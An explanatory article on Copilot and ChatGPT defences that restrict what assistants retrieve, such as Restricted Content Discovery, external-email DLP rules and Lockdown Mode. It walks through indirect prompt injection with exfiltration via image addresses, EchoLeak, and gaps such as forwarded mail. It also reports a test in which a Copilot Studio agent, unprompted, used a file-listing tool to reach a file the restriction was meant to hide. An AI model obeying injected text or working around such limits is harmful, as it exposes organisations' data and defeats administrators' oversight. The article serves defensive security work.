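# Restricting what AI assistants can read and retrieve as a security defence

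## What do these defences restrict, and which layer are they meant not to depend on?

AI assistants for office work answer questions using an organisation's own emails, files, chats and calendars. When an employee types a question, a search system finds relevant material, and a language model, a program that generates text in reply to text, uses it to write an answer. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, does this inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft applications.

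This arrangement creates two risks for an organisation. The assistant may use documents the organisation wanted to keep from it, and it may follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a message. Many safeguards inspect content when a request is made, for example by reading a file's label or scanning an email for suspicious wording. Other defences act earlier. An administrator limits what the assistant can read and retrieve, so that less material is exposed if an inspection fails. Some of these limits keep out text written by outsiders, and others block access to sensitive document sites. Their advocates claim that the limits keep working when inspection fails. Judging that claim requires knowing how an assistant puts an answer together.

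### One question, from storage to screen

Suppose an employee in a purchasing department asks Copilot, "What did we agree with the supplier?" The supplier's emails are in the employee's inbox, and the employee's replies are in Sent Items. The signed contract is on a site in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared document libraries. The supplier's price list is on the public web. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* sorts such material into work data, the web and content that the user attaches, and calls connecting an answer to it "grounding". Grounding means giving the model retrieved documents or messages so that it answers from them and does not rely on its general training alone.

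The assistant finds the right items among millions by consulting a retrieval index, a searchable catalogue of the stored material. Microsoft describes the index behind Copilot as both lexical and semantic. The lexical part matches words, while the semantic part represents pieces of text as vectors, long lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The search then returns the items nearest to the question. In Microsoft's example, a user wants the email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work. The search also covers words close in meaning, such as "elated" and "amazed", so it can find the email even if it doesn't contain the word "praise". In the purchasing case, the search could return an email reading "we can live with 4 per cent" although it contains neither "agree" nor "supplier".

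User permissions limit what the assistant can select. Microsoft states in its description of Copilot's architecture that the product's access always follows the permissions of the signed-in user, so the search should not return a file that the employee could not open by hand. But if someone once shared the contract site with the whole company, every employee's assistant can find the contract. The set of sources from which an assistant can retrieve is its retrieval scope, and user permissions set only the outer limit of that scope. The search also selects text by similarity of meaning, which does not show whether the text is honest. An email from a stranger that resembles supplier correspondence therefore has a fair chance of being selected for a question about suppliers.

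After items are selected and before they reach the model, code called the enforcement layer reads labels and rules at the time of the request and determines whether the assistant may use each item. Permitted items go into the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer: the user's question, the operator's standing instructions and the retrieved material. Microsoft (2025) describes this step as plain concatenation, in which the software appends the outside text to the user's request and sends the model the combined result. The model does not have separate inputs for instructions and evidence, and it can quote, summarise or obey only what is in the context, unless it can call tools to fetch more.

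The model then generates a response. Copilot queries the index again for what Microsoft calls post-processing, then sends the response to the application, which displays it with its citations, links and formatting. Displaying the response can also create a security risk. If it contains an image whose address points to an outside server, the user's browser contacts that server to load the image, and the address can carry data.

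### Where labels, policies and detectors act

A sensitivity label is a mark such as "Confidential" on a file or email. It blocks nothing by itself, and its name does not show which usage rights it grants or whether any rule for Copilot covers it. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, advises administrators to open a file from their most secret library and check both before promising anyone that Copilot cannot read it.

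A label can encrypt a document and give each reader specific usage rights, including VIEW (reading the document) and EXTRACT (copying text out of it). According to Microsoft, if a user has VIEW but not EXTRACT, Copilot will not summarise the document but can offer the user a link to open it.

The other route is a data loss prevention (DLP) policy. Microsoft describes such policies as a way for an organisation to find sensitive items across its services and guard against leaks. In the version for Copilot, an administrator can write a rule that excludes files and emails with a chosen label from processing. Microsoft notes that an excluded item can still appear among an answer's citations, but Copilot does not use its content. The search has therefore already found the item when the rule withholds its text. If the supplier contract is labelled "Highly Confidential" and a rule covers that label,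 the purchasing employee would get an answer built from the emails, perhaps with a link to a contract whose terms Copilot has not read.

The same documentation shows that the rule protects only items that meet its conditions. It covers emails sent on or after 1 January 2025 and does not cover calendar invitations. Policy changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. The rule originally covered only files in Microsoft's own cloud storage. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) describes an extension, rolling out from mid-April, that applies the rule to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they are stored. Files do not inherit the label of the SharePoint site that holds them, so marking the site "Confidential" leaves the contract unlabelled. Copilot also cannot read labels from other organisations, so the customer's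 rule cannot act on a "Confidential" label that the supplier applied to its own attachment.

A separate type of DLP rule examines what the user types. If it finds, say, a credit card number, it stops Copilot from replying or from sending the query to a web search. It does not examine the contents of files uploaded with the prompt.

Other detectors look for injected instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an assistant will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The instructions can be invisible to people, for example white text on a white background, but they need no special format and can be in a plain text file. Microsoft uses defences at several stages. As the software assembles the context, a technique called Spotlighting marks the outside text by adding delimiters around it, inserting a special character between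 its words or encoding it, and the model's standing instructions are to obey nothing inside the marked part. A classifier called Prompt Shields, trained on known attacks, checks the input for signs of injection before it can influence the output. After generation, other code blocks certain images and links that could leak data.

Microsoft divides all such measures into probabilistic and deterministic ones. Probabilistic measures, such as Spotlighting and Prompt Shields, make a successful attack less likely but will miss some attacks. Deterministic measures guarantee that a particular attack cannot succeed, even though the model itself behaves unpredictably. Microsoft puts fine-grained access controls in this class, with labels and DLP policies as examples. The guarantee depends on the software that applies the rule, and an error in that code can make the rule fail consistently.

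### Two different failures

In the first kind of failure, the check does not work. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reported that early in 2026 a code error let Copilot Chat, the assistant's chat window, use emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Such a bug can expose information without an attacker. In the purchasing case, the employee might have a labelled draft that records the highest price the company would pay, and an ordinary question about the supplier could bring that figure into a summary. The employee already had permission to open the draft, but the bug overrides the organisation's decision to keep its text away from the assistant. That removes the protection against someone pasting the summary into a message to the supplier.

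A prompt injection can succeed even when every label check works as designed. Suppose the contract has no label and the employee is entitled to read it, so Copilot retrieves it properly. Copilot also retrieves an email from someone posing as the supplier, containing an instruction to put the contract price in an image's address. Both retrievals are allowed, but the model follows the email's instruction and misuses the contract. EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot that Microsoft patched in June 2025, started from a single malicious email in roughly this way.

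An exfiltration channel is a route by which data in the context can reach an attacker. Images are one such channel, and Microsoft also lists links that the user clicks, tools that can write to public places, and covert channels, in which the attacker learns one bit at a time from whether the assistant calls a tool. Theft by injection needs a hostile instruction in the context, something worth stealing within the assistant's reach, and a channel out. Blocking images and links closes channels, while restrictions on what an assistant can read aim to keep hostile instructions out of the context and valuable data out of reach.

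### What each restriction is for

Limiting external content is meant to keep hostile instructions out. External content is material written by people outside the organisation or people the user does not trust, such as incoming email and web pages. If the impostor's email never reaches the model, the model cannot follow it. Microsoft's *Domain exclusion for web grounding* describes a small example of this restriction. Since July 2026, administrators have been able to name up to 1,000 web domains that Copilot must not use for its answers, although the feature is off until someone configures it. Limiting external content does not prevent the bug in the labelled-draft example, because the employee wrote the draft. It also makes the purchasing question harder to answer, because the supplier's half of the agreement is external content.

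Limiting retrieval scope is meant to keep secrets out of the model's context. Restricted Content Discovery (RCD), a Microsoft setting, hides a SharePoint site's files from organisation-wide search and from Copilot without changing who may open them. If RCD covers a site that holds a contract, an impostor's email might still reach the model and the model might still obey it, but the contract should not be in the context to steal. Limiting retrieval is also meant to help when a bug makes a policy check approve every file it receives, because the search never passes it the hidden files.

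This reasoning fits Microsoft's advice that organisations should assume prompt injection is inevitable and design systems to contain it. Someone who accepts that advice has a reason to care more about what a deceived model can reach than about how likely it is to be deceived. Neither restriction can replace the other, though. An assistant that reads no outside text can still summarise a secret because of a faulty check, and one with no access to the secret sites can still follow a stranger's instructions using whatever else it finds.

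### The claim that the restrictions survive a broken check

The claim became prominent with the bug of early 2026. That February, VentureBeat published *Microsoft Copilot ignored sensitivity labels twice in eight months*, which grouped the bug with EchoLeak and set out a five-point audit for security managers. Two of the points are the restrictions, and the other three are testing whether DLP works, searching logs and preparing for incidents inside a supplier's systems.

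VentureBeat recommends blocking external content from reaching Copilot's context by disabling external email context in the settings and restricting Markdown, a simple formatting notation that can produce links and images. It says this deals with prompt injection by "removing the attack surface entirely". It also recommends turning on RCD for sites with sensitive data. It argues that it then makes no difference whether a code bug or an injected prompt caused the failure, because "the data never enters the context window in the first place", and it calls RCD the containment layer that "does not depend on the enforcement point that broke".

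VentureBeat claims independence from the failed enforcement layer only for RCD. It recommends blocking external content as a defence against injection, and does not suggest that this would have helped with the bug. SuperAlign, a vendor, soon repeated the claim without this distinction, saying of both restrictions: "These controls are not dependent on the enforcement layer that failed." Evidence about RCD cannot establish this broader claim.

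The enforcement point that failed in the bug was different from the defences that the EchoLeak attack defeated, though VentureBeat writes that both incidents had the same outcome, with Copilot processing data it had been explicitly told not to touch. By VentureBeat's account, the EchoLeak email got past an injection classifier, the redaction of external links, a browser rule about which servers a page may contact, and a safeguard on reference mentions. None of these four defences is a sensitivity label or a DLP policy. A restriction might well be independent of the enforcement point that failed in the bug but not of these four defences, or the reverse.

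The argument relies on a simple picture of three layers. The retrieval layer selects content, the enforcement layer controls what the model may see, and the generation layer writes the answer. In this picture, RCD acts in the retrieval layer, before the enforcement layer, where the fault occurs, so the model never receives the restricted text and cannot repeat it. Whether the restriction actually keeps the text from the model while the enforcement layer is failing depends on where in the system the restriction is implemented.

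SharePoint offers two ways to keep a site out of Copilot's searches. An administrator can set the site not to appear in search results at all, which, according to Microsoft, excludes its content from both Microsoft Search and the semantic index. A faulty check then has no entry to release. The other way is RCD. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes it as a site-level property that the system passes to the search index, while the content stays in the index so that functions such as legal searches continue to work. Some code must therefore check the property whenever Copilot searches. That code may be well separated from the code that applies DLP policies, but the restriction still depends on it working. A filter that drops outsiders' emails at the time of a request would also depend on a working check.

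A common-cause failure occurs when one shared fault disables two or more safeguards together. There is some reason to ask whether that happened here, since VentureBeat reports that the bug let labelled messages enter Copilot's "retrieval set". That wording suggests the fault was close to the retrieval layer, which RCD relies on.

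## How is sensitive content taken out of an assistant's retrieval?

RCD hides a site's files but leaves them in the search index. SharePoint adds a flag to each file's entry, and Copilot's search skips flagged entries.

### From one setting to a flag on every file

An administrator who wants to hide the site that holds the purchasing department's supplier contract can select the site in the SharePoint admin centre and turn on "Restrict content from Microsoft 365 Copilot". A one-line command in PowerShell, Microsoft's scripting tool, does the same.

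SharePoint stores this setting once for the whole site, but its index has a separate entry for every file. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* explains that a background process must find each file and reindex it with the flag before the restriction takes effect. After that, when the employee asks what the company agreed with the supplier, Copilot ignores the contract and answers from the emails. The article is a good source for these details because the Microsoft manager in charge of RCD read it before publication. It adds that DLP rules for labelled files use the same approach.

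In a reply to a reader, the author wrote that RCD also leaves the semantic index unchanged, and that it applies the block in search, which Copilot depends on. The contract's words and vector therefore both stay in storage after the site disappears from Copilot's results.

Microsoft warns that reindexing a site with more than 500,000 items could take more than a week, and the delay also grows with the number of sites changing at the same time. If an administrator restricts several hundred sites the day before Copilot goes live, the updates will queue, and Copilot may keep finding files on those sites until they are reindexed. Checking the setting in PowerShell doesn't show whether a site is hidden yet, because the command returns the site's property, which changes before the index does. Lifting the restriction requires much the same reindexing.

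The restriction also ends if someone turns it off. Microsoft's *SharePoint Advanced Management* (2026) describes a preview, available since March, in which central administrators can let site managers control RCD. This delegation is off by default, each change needs a written justification, and the audit log records it. Still, a site manager who wants Copilot to find one document could expose the whole site to it.

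### Routes that the flag leaves open

RCD does not affect searches that start inside the restricted site, or Microsoft 365's feed and recommendations. Administrators cannot apply it to OneDrive, where employees keep their personal work files. RCD also has no effect on a document that is already open. If the employee opens the contract in Word and asks Copilot to summarise it, the text still goes into the context.

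Until the summer of 2026, a further exception allowed Copilot to find a file on a restricted site for any user who had recently viewed, edited or shared it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) traces this to the lists of recently used files that Office keeps for its applications, which let restricted files back into search.

On 14 July, Microsoft (2026) announced the end of the exception in notice MC1427972. Recently used files on restricted sites no longer appear in Copilot or Microsoft 365 search, and the Copilot button and AI menus disappear from those sites. The change applies automatically to existing restrictions. According to the older documentation, users could also find files they owned on a restricted site. The notice does not mention ownership separately, but it states broadly that content from these sites will no longer surface.

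Office 365 for IT Pros calls the old exception a corner case and does not expect closing it to have a dramatic effect. That seems right for accidental oversharing, since an employee who stumbles on a stranger's salary file has usually not opened it before. It is less convincing for prompt injection, because an attacker after contract terms would send the malicious email to someone who negotiates contracts, and that person has probably opened the contract recently. Under the old rule, RCD therefore gave the least protection to the people who handled sensitive files most.

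Microsoft first planned to finish the rollout in late July. On 4 August, with deployment under way, it moved the expected completion to late September 2026. These are planned dates, so the change may not have reached every organisation. An administrator can check by opening a file on a restricted site and then asking Copilot about its contents in a new chat.

Heil (2026), in *Restricted Content Discovery Hides Files. It Doesn’t Stop Your Agents*, describes a test from the autumn by Julian Kusenberg and Tomislav Karafilov that shows a different gap. They turned on RCD for a site with two Word documents and searched for a distinctive keyword, using an account with full access to the files. SharePoint's organisation-wide search, Copilot Chat and Copilot Search all found nothing. They then asked an agent built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom assistants, which had the same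 site configured as its knowledge source.

The agent ran a lexical search and a semantic search, and neither returned any results. After trying several variations, it switched to a tool called "Filter SharePoint Files by Metadata", which listed the site's files by modification date, including the restricted file. The agent analysed that file and returned a summary with citations, although nobody had told it to look for another way to reach the file.

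The test covered one tenant (one organisation's Microsoft 365 environment) and two documents, and the agent bypassed no permission, because the user could have opened the file by hand. But the result conflicts with Office 365 for IT Pros, which states that RCD's block extends to Copilot agents. The most likely explanation is that the block works on search results, and a tool that lists a folder does not search. In *Restricted Content Discovery*, on Microsoft's community forum, an administrator had already asked whether RCD applies to custom search applications and programs that query Microsoft's data interface directly. The documentation names only certain services, and Kusenberg and Karafilov's result is a reason not to assume that RCD applies anywhere else.

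An argument that restricted data "never enters the context window" therefore needs a complete list of the ways an assistant can obtain a file. The same difficulty arises in systems that store knowledge as a graph and answer by moving from one item to linked ones. Checking the user's rights at the starting item is not enough there, because a link can lead to something the user may not read. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists a defence, Retrieval Pivot, that repeats the authorisation check at every hop. (Retrieval-augmented generation is the research name for answering from retrieved text.)

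### Allow lists, search settings, labels and permissions

RCD is a deny list, so every site is open to Copilot until someone restricts it. Restricted SharePoint Search, an older Microsoft feature, uses an allow list instead. Only the sites an administrator names are included in organisation-wide search and Copilot. According to Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search*, the list holds up to 100 sites. A hub site, which groups related sites, counts as one entry however many sites belong to it, so the list can cover many more than 100 sites.

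Despite the allow list, users can still find their own OneDrive files, chats, emails and calendars. They can also find files from sites they visit often, files colleagues shared with them directly and files they have viewed, edited or created, up to the latest 2,000 items across those categories. The feature takes effect within an hour, presumably because a short list of permitted sites does not require a new flag on every file.

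The main security advantage of an allow list over a deny list such as RCD is that forgotten sites stay hidden instead of searchable. But the allow list hides sites from people as well as from Copilot, including employees who have no Copilot licence. Practical 365's *New Sensitivity Label Setting Prevents Transmission of Data to Microsoft Content Services* describes this as handicapping search to make up for years of careless site management.

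Microsoft (2026) blocked new use of the feature from 31 July 2026 and will switch it off on 31 January 2027, with no extensions. It will not convert existing allow lists into RCD settings, and it warns that restricted content may become discoverable if an organisation does nothing. Mats Warnolf AB's *Copilot Search i SharePoint och OneDrive* (2026), a Swedish consultant's post of 12 November, gives the same January date and warns that content hidden since Copilot's arrival will become searchable again. To keep the same limits, an organisation with 3,000 sites and 100 allowed ones would have to restrict the other 2,900, all of which would join the reindexing queue. Microsoft also cautions against overusing RCD, because Copilot's answers get worse when it has less content to draw on.

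A blunter setting stops a SharePoint site from appearing in search results at all. Unlike RCD, it blocks searches made inside the site as well as organisation-wide ones, so the purchasing team could no longer search its own contracts.

Labels can restrict content too, through a setting called BlockContentAnalysisServices. It stops Office applications from sending a labelled file's text to Microsoft's content services. Copilot in Word depends on sending that text, so its buttons go grey. When Practical 365 tested the setting in mid-2024, while it was in preview, a user working in another document could still name the labelled file in a prompt and Copilot would use its contents. The separate Copilot chat application could also find and use labelled files that the user hadn't named. In that version, the label stopped Copilot from working on the open document but left chat able to retrieve it,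 which is nearly the reverse of what RCD does.

The setting also interferes with other safeguards. When an Outlook user types a credit card number into a message with such a label, the usual DLP warning does not appear, because Outlook does not send the text for inspection. DLP checks on the server can still block the message.

Double key encryption is stricter. The customer keeps one of the two keys, so Microsoft's services, including Copilot, cannot decrypt the file. Even if code misreads a flag and approves the file, the service still has only encrypted text.

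An organisation can also withdraw permissions. Restricted Access Control, another SharePoint setting, limits a site or OneDrive account to chosen groups. Microsoft (2026) scheduled an extension for late July that enforces these limits in Microsoft 365 search results, so people see only content the policy lets them open. Because Copilot uses the permissions of the person asking, someone outside the chosen groups should get nothing from the site through chat, an open document or an agent's file listing.

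Microsoft presents RCD as a way to gain time while an organisation corrects its permissions, and Heil likewise advises fixing permissions first and treating RCD as a temporary filter. This is sound for a site that was accidentally opened to the whole company. Correcting permissions does little for the contract negotiator, who needs access to the contract to do her job. Her assistant has the same access, so some other restriction has to stop it from using the contract if it is misled.

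### Filtering before and after the search

Designers of other retrieval systems also have to decide where in the search to put the access check. Suppose a system gives the model the ten passages closest in meaning to the question, and four of the ten closest come from a site that this user's assistant isn't allowed to use.

If four of the ten passages closest to a query are restricted, a system that filters after the search removes those four and gives the model the other six. A system that filters first searches only the passages the user's assistant may use, so the model gets the same six plus the next four permitted ones. The extra material usually gives the user a better answer.

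A system that filters after searching can compensate by fetching extra passages. If 40 per cent of the matches are restricted, it needs to fetch about 17 passages to return ten. But sensitive material tends to cluster by subject. The fifty closest matches to a question about salaries might all be on a restricted personnel site. A system that fetched fifty passages and then filtered them would return nothing, even if the public pay scales ranked fifty-first.

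Filtering first also has a drawback, because large vector indexes do not compare the question with every stored vector. Instead, a search starts somewhere in the collection and moves towards closer neighbours, keeping a queue of the most promising candidates. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) reports that when people with different access rights share one index, storage stays small, but most of the search effort goes to vectors that the person asking cannot read. The search then misses some of the best permitted matches unless the system examines more candidates.

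The alternative is a separate index for each role, such as purchasing or personnel. Each index contains only what that role may read, so nothing needs filtering. But as Han and colleagues point out, a vector that m roles share must be stored m times. A staff handbook of 200 passages, open to twelve roles, becomes 2,400 stored vectors, and any correction has to reach all twelve copies. Han and colleagues favour dividing the data into partitions that follow the organisation's access structure. Where a partition still mixes permitted and forbidden vectors, the search has to keep a longer queue. *HONEYBEE* (2025) also uses partitioning to control access to vector databases by role.

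An assistant for a group of schools in Western Australia uses a shared index. IBM's *散在するポリシーから根拠に基づく回答へ*, a Japanese-language account of the project, describes software that splits each document into passages and stores the source and access rules with each one. The software checks permissions during the search, so a teacher at one school does not receive another school's restricted material. Storing the rules beside the text makes this check fast, but in any such design a change of permission takes effect only when the stored rule changes too. RCD's delay on large sites is an example of the same problem.

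The designs also differ in what a fault would expose. In the ten-passage example, the results would be as follows.

| Design | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Filter after the search | Six permitted passages | If the filter stops working, all ten closest passages, four of them restricted |
| Filter before the search | Ten permitted passages | If the filter stops working, the same ten passages, four of them restricted |
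| Separate index for sensitive material | Ten permitted passages | If the system queries the wrong index, up to ten restricted passages |
| Source never connected | Ten permitted passages | Nothing from the source itself, but possibly from copies elsewhere |

If the filter fails completely, neither shared-index design protects the data. Filtering first gives better answers. It also has a smaller security advantage, because the restricted passages never appear among the candidates. When the system filters afterwards, it has already fetched the four restricted passages, and a log, a cache or a ranking step that runs before the filter can hold their text. Both designs also fail if a file is missing its flag, because the filter then has no reason to exclude it.

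If sensitive files are kept in a separate index, a broken filter on the general index can't expose them. The remaining risks are sending a question to the wrong index and storing a file in the wrong one. If the sensitive index also requires credentials that the ordinary assistant lacks, a misdirected question returns an error and no data. This setup depends much less on any single check working than a flag in a shared index does.

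Redaction is a compromise between excluding a document and indexing it in full. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in retrieval systems, lists removing sensitive information from documents before indexing as a defence. The assistant could then search the supplier contract with the prices blacked out. A retrieval bug would expose only the redacted version, but someone has to identify every sensitive passage in advance.

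Search filters also don't protect text in a shared index from someone who can read the database directly, without going through the assistant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that early releases of several vector databases had no authentication. It cites 2023 work by Morris and colleagues showing that most of a text can be reconstructed from its vector, so someone with direct access could read much of the collection. A file hidden from search therefore still needs protection where it is stored. These findings concern vector databases in general and are not evidence of a weakness in Microsoft's index.

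An organisation can avoid these dangers by never connecting the source. It might keep the papers for a planned merger in a system with no link to the assistant, outside the assistant's flags, filters and indexes. The assistant then cannot help with the merger, and the protection lasts only until someone attaches one of the papers to an email.

### Copies that outlast the restriction

Closing a source does not delete what a search system has already copied from it. The security company Lasso documented this in February 2025 with Microsoft's general chatbot Copilot and GitHub, a service where programmers store code.

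Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) began with one of the company's own GitHub repositories, which someone had briefly made public by mistake and then made private again. GitHub now returned a "not found" error to outsiders, but Microsoft's search engine Bing had indexed the pages while they were public. ChatGPT's output sometimes indicated that the repository existed but included none of its contents. Copilot returned data from the repository, apparently from Bing's cache, its stored copies of web pages.

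Lasso then measured how much similar material the cache held. It used a public archive of GitHub activity to list organisations' repositories that had been public at some point in 2024, and checked which were no longer accessible. It then searched Bing for cached pages from those repositories and scanned them for secrets. It recovered data from 20,580 repositories, affecting 16,290 organisations, and found more than 300 private tokens, keys and other secrets. These figures show how much data could be retrieved from the cache, not how much Copilot had disclosed, because the Copilot tests that Lasso describes concerned individual repositories.

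According to Lasso, Microsoft rated the problem as low severity and called the caching behaviour acceptable. Within two weeks it still removed the cached-page links from Bing and closed the web domain that served the copies. People could no longer open the cached pages, but Copilot could still use them. On 14 January 2025, after this fix, Lasso used Copilot to retrieve code from a repository that GitHub had taken down in connection with a Microsoft lawsuit.

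The fix closed people's route to the data but left the assistant's open. RCD is meant to close the assistant's route while people keep access to the file, but both depend on someone having found every route to every copy. The Bing case involved public web pages and a public chatbot, so it isn't evidence of how quickly Microsoft 365 removes deleted files from its own index. But copies are an ordinary problem inside companies too, and Mats Warnolf AB lists a forgotten copy in OneDrive among the ways retrieval can go wrong. If the contract negotiator once saved the supplier contract to her OneDrive, restricting the SharePoint site hides only the original, and Copilot can still answer from her copy.

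## How is external content kept out of an assistant's context?

Hiding the supplier contract from Copilot doesn't keep the impostor's email out of its context, because the email arrives in an inbox that Copilot is supposed to read. That takes other controls, most of which filter text by its address, using the sender's domain for an email and the site's domain for a web page. An address is easy to check, and the wording of the text can't change the result. But the address identifies only the account or website that delivered the text, which somebody else may have written.

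### Checking who sent an email

VentureBeat advised administrators in February 2026 to disable external email context. Microsoft (2026) announced a dedicated control for this on 5 May, in notice MC1301714, with a public preview planned for June. Microsoft had planned to release the finished version between late January and late February 2027, but on 6 November it postponed the release to June 2027.

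Before the control existed, an administrator posted the question *How to prohibit Copilot from processing the content of all external mails* on Microsoft's community forum. The workaround suggested in reply was to automatically put a restrictive sensitivity label on every message from an external sender.

The new control doesn't use labels. An administrator creates a DLP policy for Copilot with a condition that matches email received from external users. When the purchasing employee asks what the company agreed with the supplier, the service compares each sender's domain with the organisation's accepted domains, which are those it has registered as its own for email. Copilot leaves out any message from a domain that isn't on that list. According to Microsoft, the exclusion covers grounding, summaries and citations, whereas a label rule can leave an excluded item among the citations. The employee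 can still open the email, and she sees a notice that a policy excluded some content.

The check uses only the sender's domain. An attacker can reword an instruction until a classifier such as Prompt Shields misses it, but rewording does not change the domain it came from. The drawback is that Copilot also ignores the real supplier's emails.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a simple trial in which Copilot could not find a message from Google about Google Payments while the DLP policy was on, although the message was still in the inbox. The policy also blocked mail that had arrived before it existed. An employee could therefore get different answers to the same question before and after an administrator turns the policy on.

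The control is off by default, and sources disagree about how to limit it to some employees. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests using an administrative unit, a named subset of an organisation's accounts, to cover only executives whom attackers might target. Microsoft's documentation says that DLP policies for Copilot don't support administrative units. Asböck (2026), in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, describes choosing the affected users in the policy itself, which is probably safer.

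According to Microsoft's product roadmap, the control also covers agents built in Copilot Studio and published to Microsoft 365 Copilot. In Kusenberg and Karafilov's test, a Copilot Studio agent got around RCD by listing files instead of searching for them, so administrators would do well to try the email control on an agent before relying on it.

Microsoft built the control as a DLP policy, so it depends on the enforcement layer. Software has to compare the domains and apply the rule, and Copilot has to exclude the content that the rule blocks. SuperAlign's claim that blocking external content does not depend on that layer therefore doesn't fit Microsoft's design.

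### Five routes into the purchasing department

An outsider's text can reach the employee in several ways, and the sender test was built for one of them.

| How the text arrives | Does the sender test exclude it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider emails the employee directly | Yes | Microsoft's documentation |
| A colleague forwards the outsider's email | No, because the colleague is now the sender | Inference |
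| A guest user shares a file on a SharePoint site | No, because the test applies to email | Inference |
| The employee saves an attachment to OneDrive | No, because the saved file has no sender to check | Inference |
| An attacker writes from a colleague's hijacked account | No, because the domain is the organisation's own | Inference |

The four inferences follow from the design of the test, and Microsoft's notice directly supports two of them. The notice lists SharePoint, OneDrive and internal email among the trusted sources that Copilot continues to use. For this control, "trusted" therefore means stored inside the organisation or sent from one of its own addresses.

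Forwarding is probably the most common gap, because people routinely forward messages without being asked. An attacker could also request it by writing "Please pass this on to whoever handles pricing." Replies have the same effect. Suppose an employee answers the impostor with "Thanks, I'll check with finance." Her email program normally copies the impostor's message underneath and saves her reply in Sent Items under her own address. Copilot would exclude the original message, but it could still retrieve her reply, which quotes the planted instruction.

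An organisation could apply the retrieval restrictions described earlier to guest files by putting everything that guests can edit on separate sites and turning on RCD for those sites. The purpose would be to keep untrusted text out rather than to protect secrets, but RCD would have the same gaps for open documents and agents. Saved attachments are harder to separate because they end up among the employee's own files in OneDrive, which RCD does not cover.

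Checking sender addresses cannot catch messages sent from a hijacked internal account, because the address is genuine. A message with a forged internal address would presumably pass too, unless the email system had already rejected it.

The test also wrongly excludes some trusted email. Some companies link several Microsoft 365 tenants, up to a limit of five, as a multi-tenant organisation. Office 365 for IT Pros points out that the control still treats email from a linked tenant as external. A purchasing team in one subsidiary would lose Copilot's help with messages from the finance team in another, even though Microsoft designed the link to establish trust between their tenants.

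### Turning off web search, or limiting it to chosen sites

The web gives attackers more opportunity than email because anyone can publish a page for an assistant to find. The simplest restriction is to turn search off. In OpenAI's agent tools for developers, built-in web search is off unless the developer includes it. Asking for a search in the prompt does not turn it on, so an instruction planted in an email should not be able to either. Web text can still reach the assistant in other ways, such as when a colleague pastes an article into a document.

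Copilot's DLP rule on web searches is meant to keep sensitive numbers from the search provider, not to keep web content out of Copilot's context. When an employee's question contains such a number, Copilot still answers from internal sources. If the next question doesn't contain one, it can bring in web pages as usual.

A developer who needs search can restrict it to named sites. OpenAI's setting accepts up to 100 domains, and no domain filter applies if the developer leaves it out. RubyDoc.info's *OpenAI::Models::Responses::WebSearchTool::Filters*, a reference page for OpenAI's Ruby software library, shows a field for allowed domains and none for blocked ones. Microsoft's domain exclusion for Copilot instead blocks listed domains and leaves the rest of the web open.

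An allow list is much stronger than a block list against a deliberate attacker. Someone whose site is on a block list can quickly register a new domain. To get past an allow list, the attacker has to put text on one of the permitted sites.

Attackers can easily post text on many of the sites that a domain list permits. Suppose the purchasing department's assistant may search only the websites of three suppliers, and one of them has an online shop with customer reviews. Anyone who can post a review can put an instruction on a permitted domain. A domain list can't admit the supplier's product description and exclude the review below it. Lists work best with sites where only the owner publishes, and a list that includes a forum or a code-sharing service admits text from many strangers.

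Older software may not support these limits. OpenAI keeps an earlier version of its search tool available for existing applications, but that version does not support domain filters or the setting that controls live web access. An organisation using it would have to move to the newer tool to restrict domains or live access.

### Cached pages and Lockdown Mode

An assistant can also read saved copies of web pages instead of live sites. OpenAI offers developers this as a "cached" search mode, but search is live by default. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service, has a similar switch in its web search tool, and live access also requires an administrator's permission. Live access is on by default in the developer's request, but Amazon's standard permission package for the service does not include it. If a developer forgets to turn off live access and lacks the permission, AWS refuses it, and the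 model answers from search results and cached pages, which may be less current, and reports that it could not reach the live web.

The best-known use of cached pages is ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which limits browsing to cached content so that no live request leaves OpenAI's controlled network. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting in February for business, education and healthcare customers, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts from June.

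Cached browsing closes an exfiltration channel. Suppose a user has given ChatGPT a supplier contract, and a web page contains a hidden instruction to open an address on the attacker's server with the contract price added to the end. In ordinary browsing, the request reaches the server and the attacker reads the price in its log. With cached browsing, ChatGPT looks for a saved copy of the page at that address and sends no request to the server.

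The cache can still contain a hostile page. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* says that the setting does not keep injections out of what ChatGPT processes, and that one in a cached page or an uploaded file could still affect an answer. Caching does limit the attacker in some ways. A page published an hour ago may not be in the cache yet, and a website can't serve ChatGPT a special version at the moment of the request. But a malicious comment that the site's owner has deleted could survive in a saved copy, just as Bing's cache kept GitHub pages after they became private. These effects are inferences, and OpenAI does not claim that caching filters the input.

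Lockdown Mode also turns off deep research, in which ChatGPT investigates a question across many pages, and agent mode, in which it carries out tasks online. It stops ChatGPT from downloading files and may stop it from displaying images. File uploads, memory and conversation sharing still work. Lockdown Mode does not restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

On a personal account, the user turns on Lockdown Mode and can turn it off for a single chat. In a company's managed workspace, an administrator assigns people to a Lockdown Mode role, and its limits apply even if another role would grant a capability it restricts.

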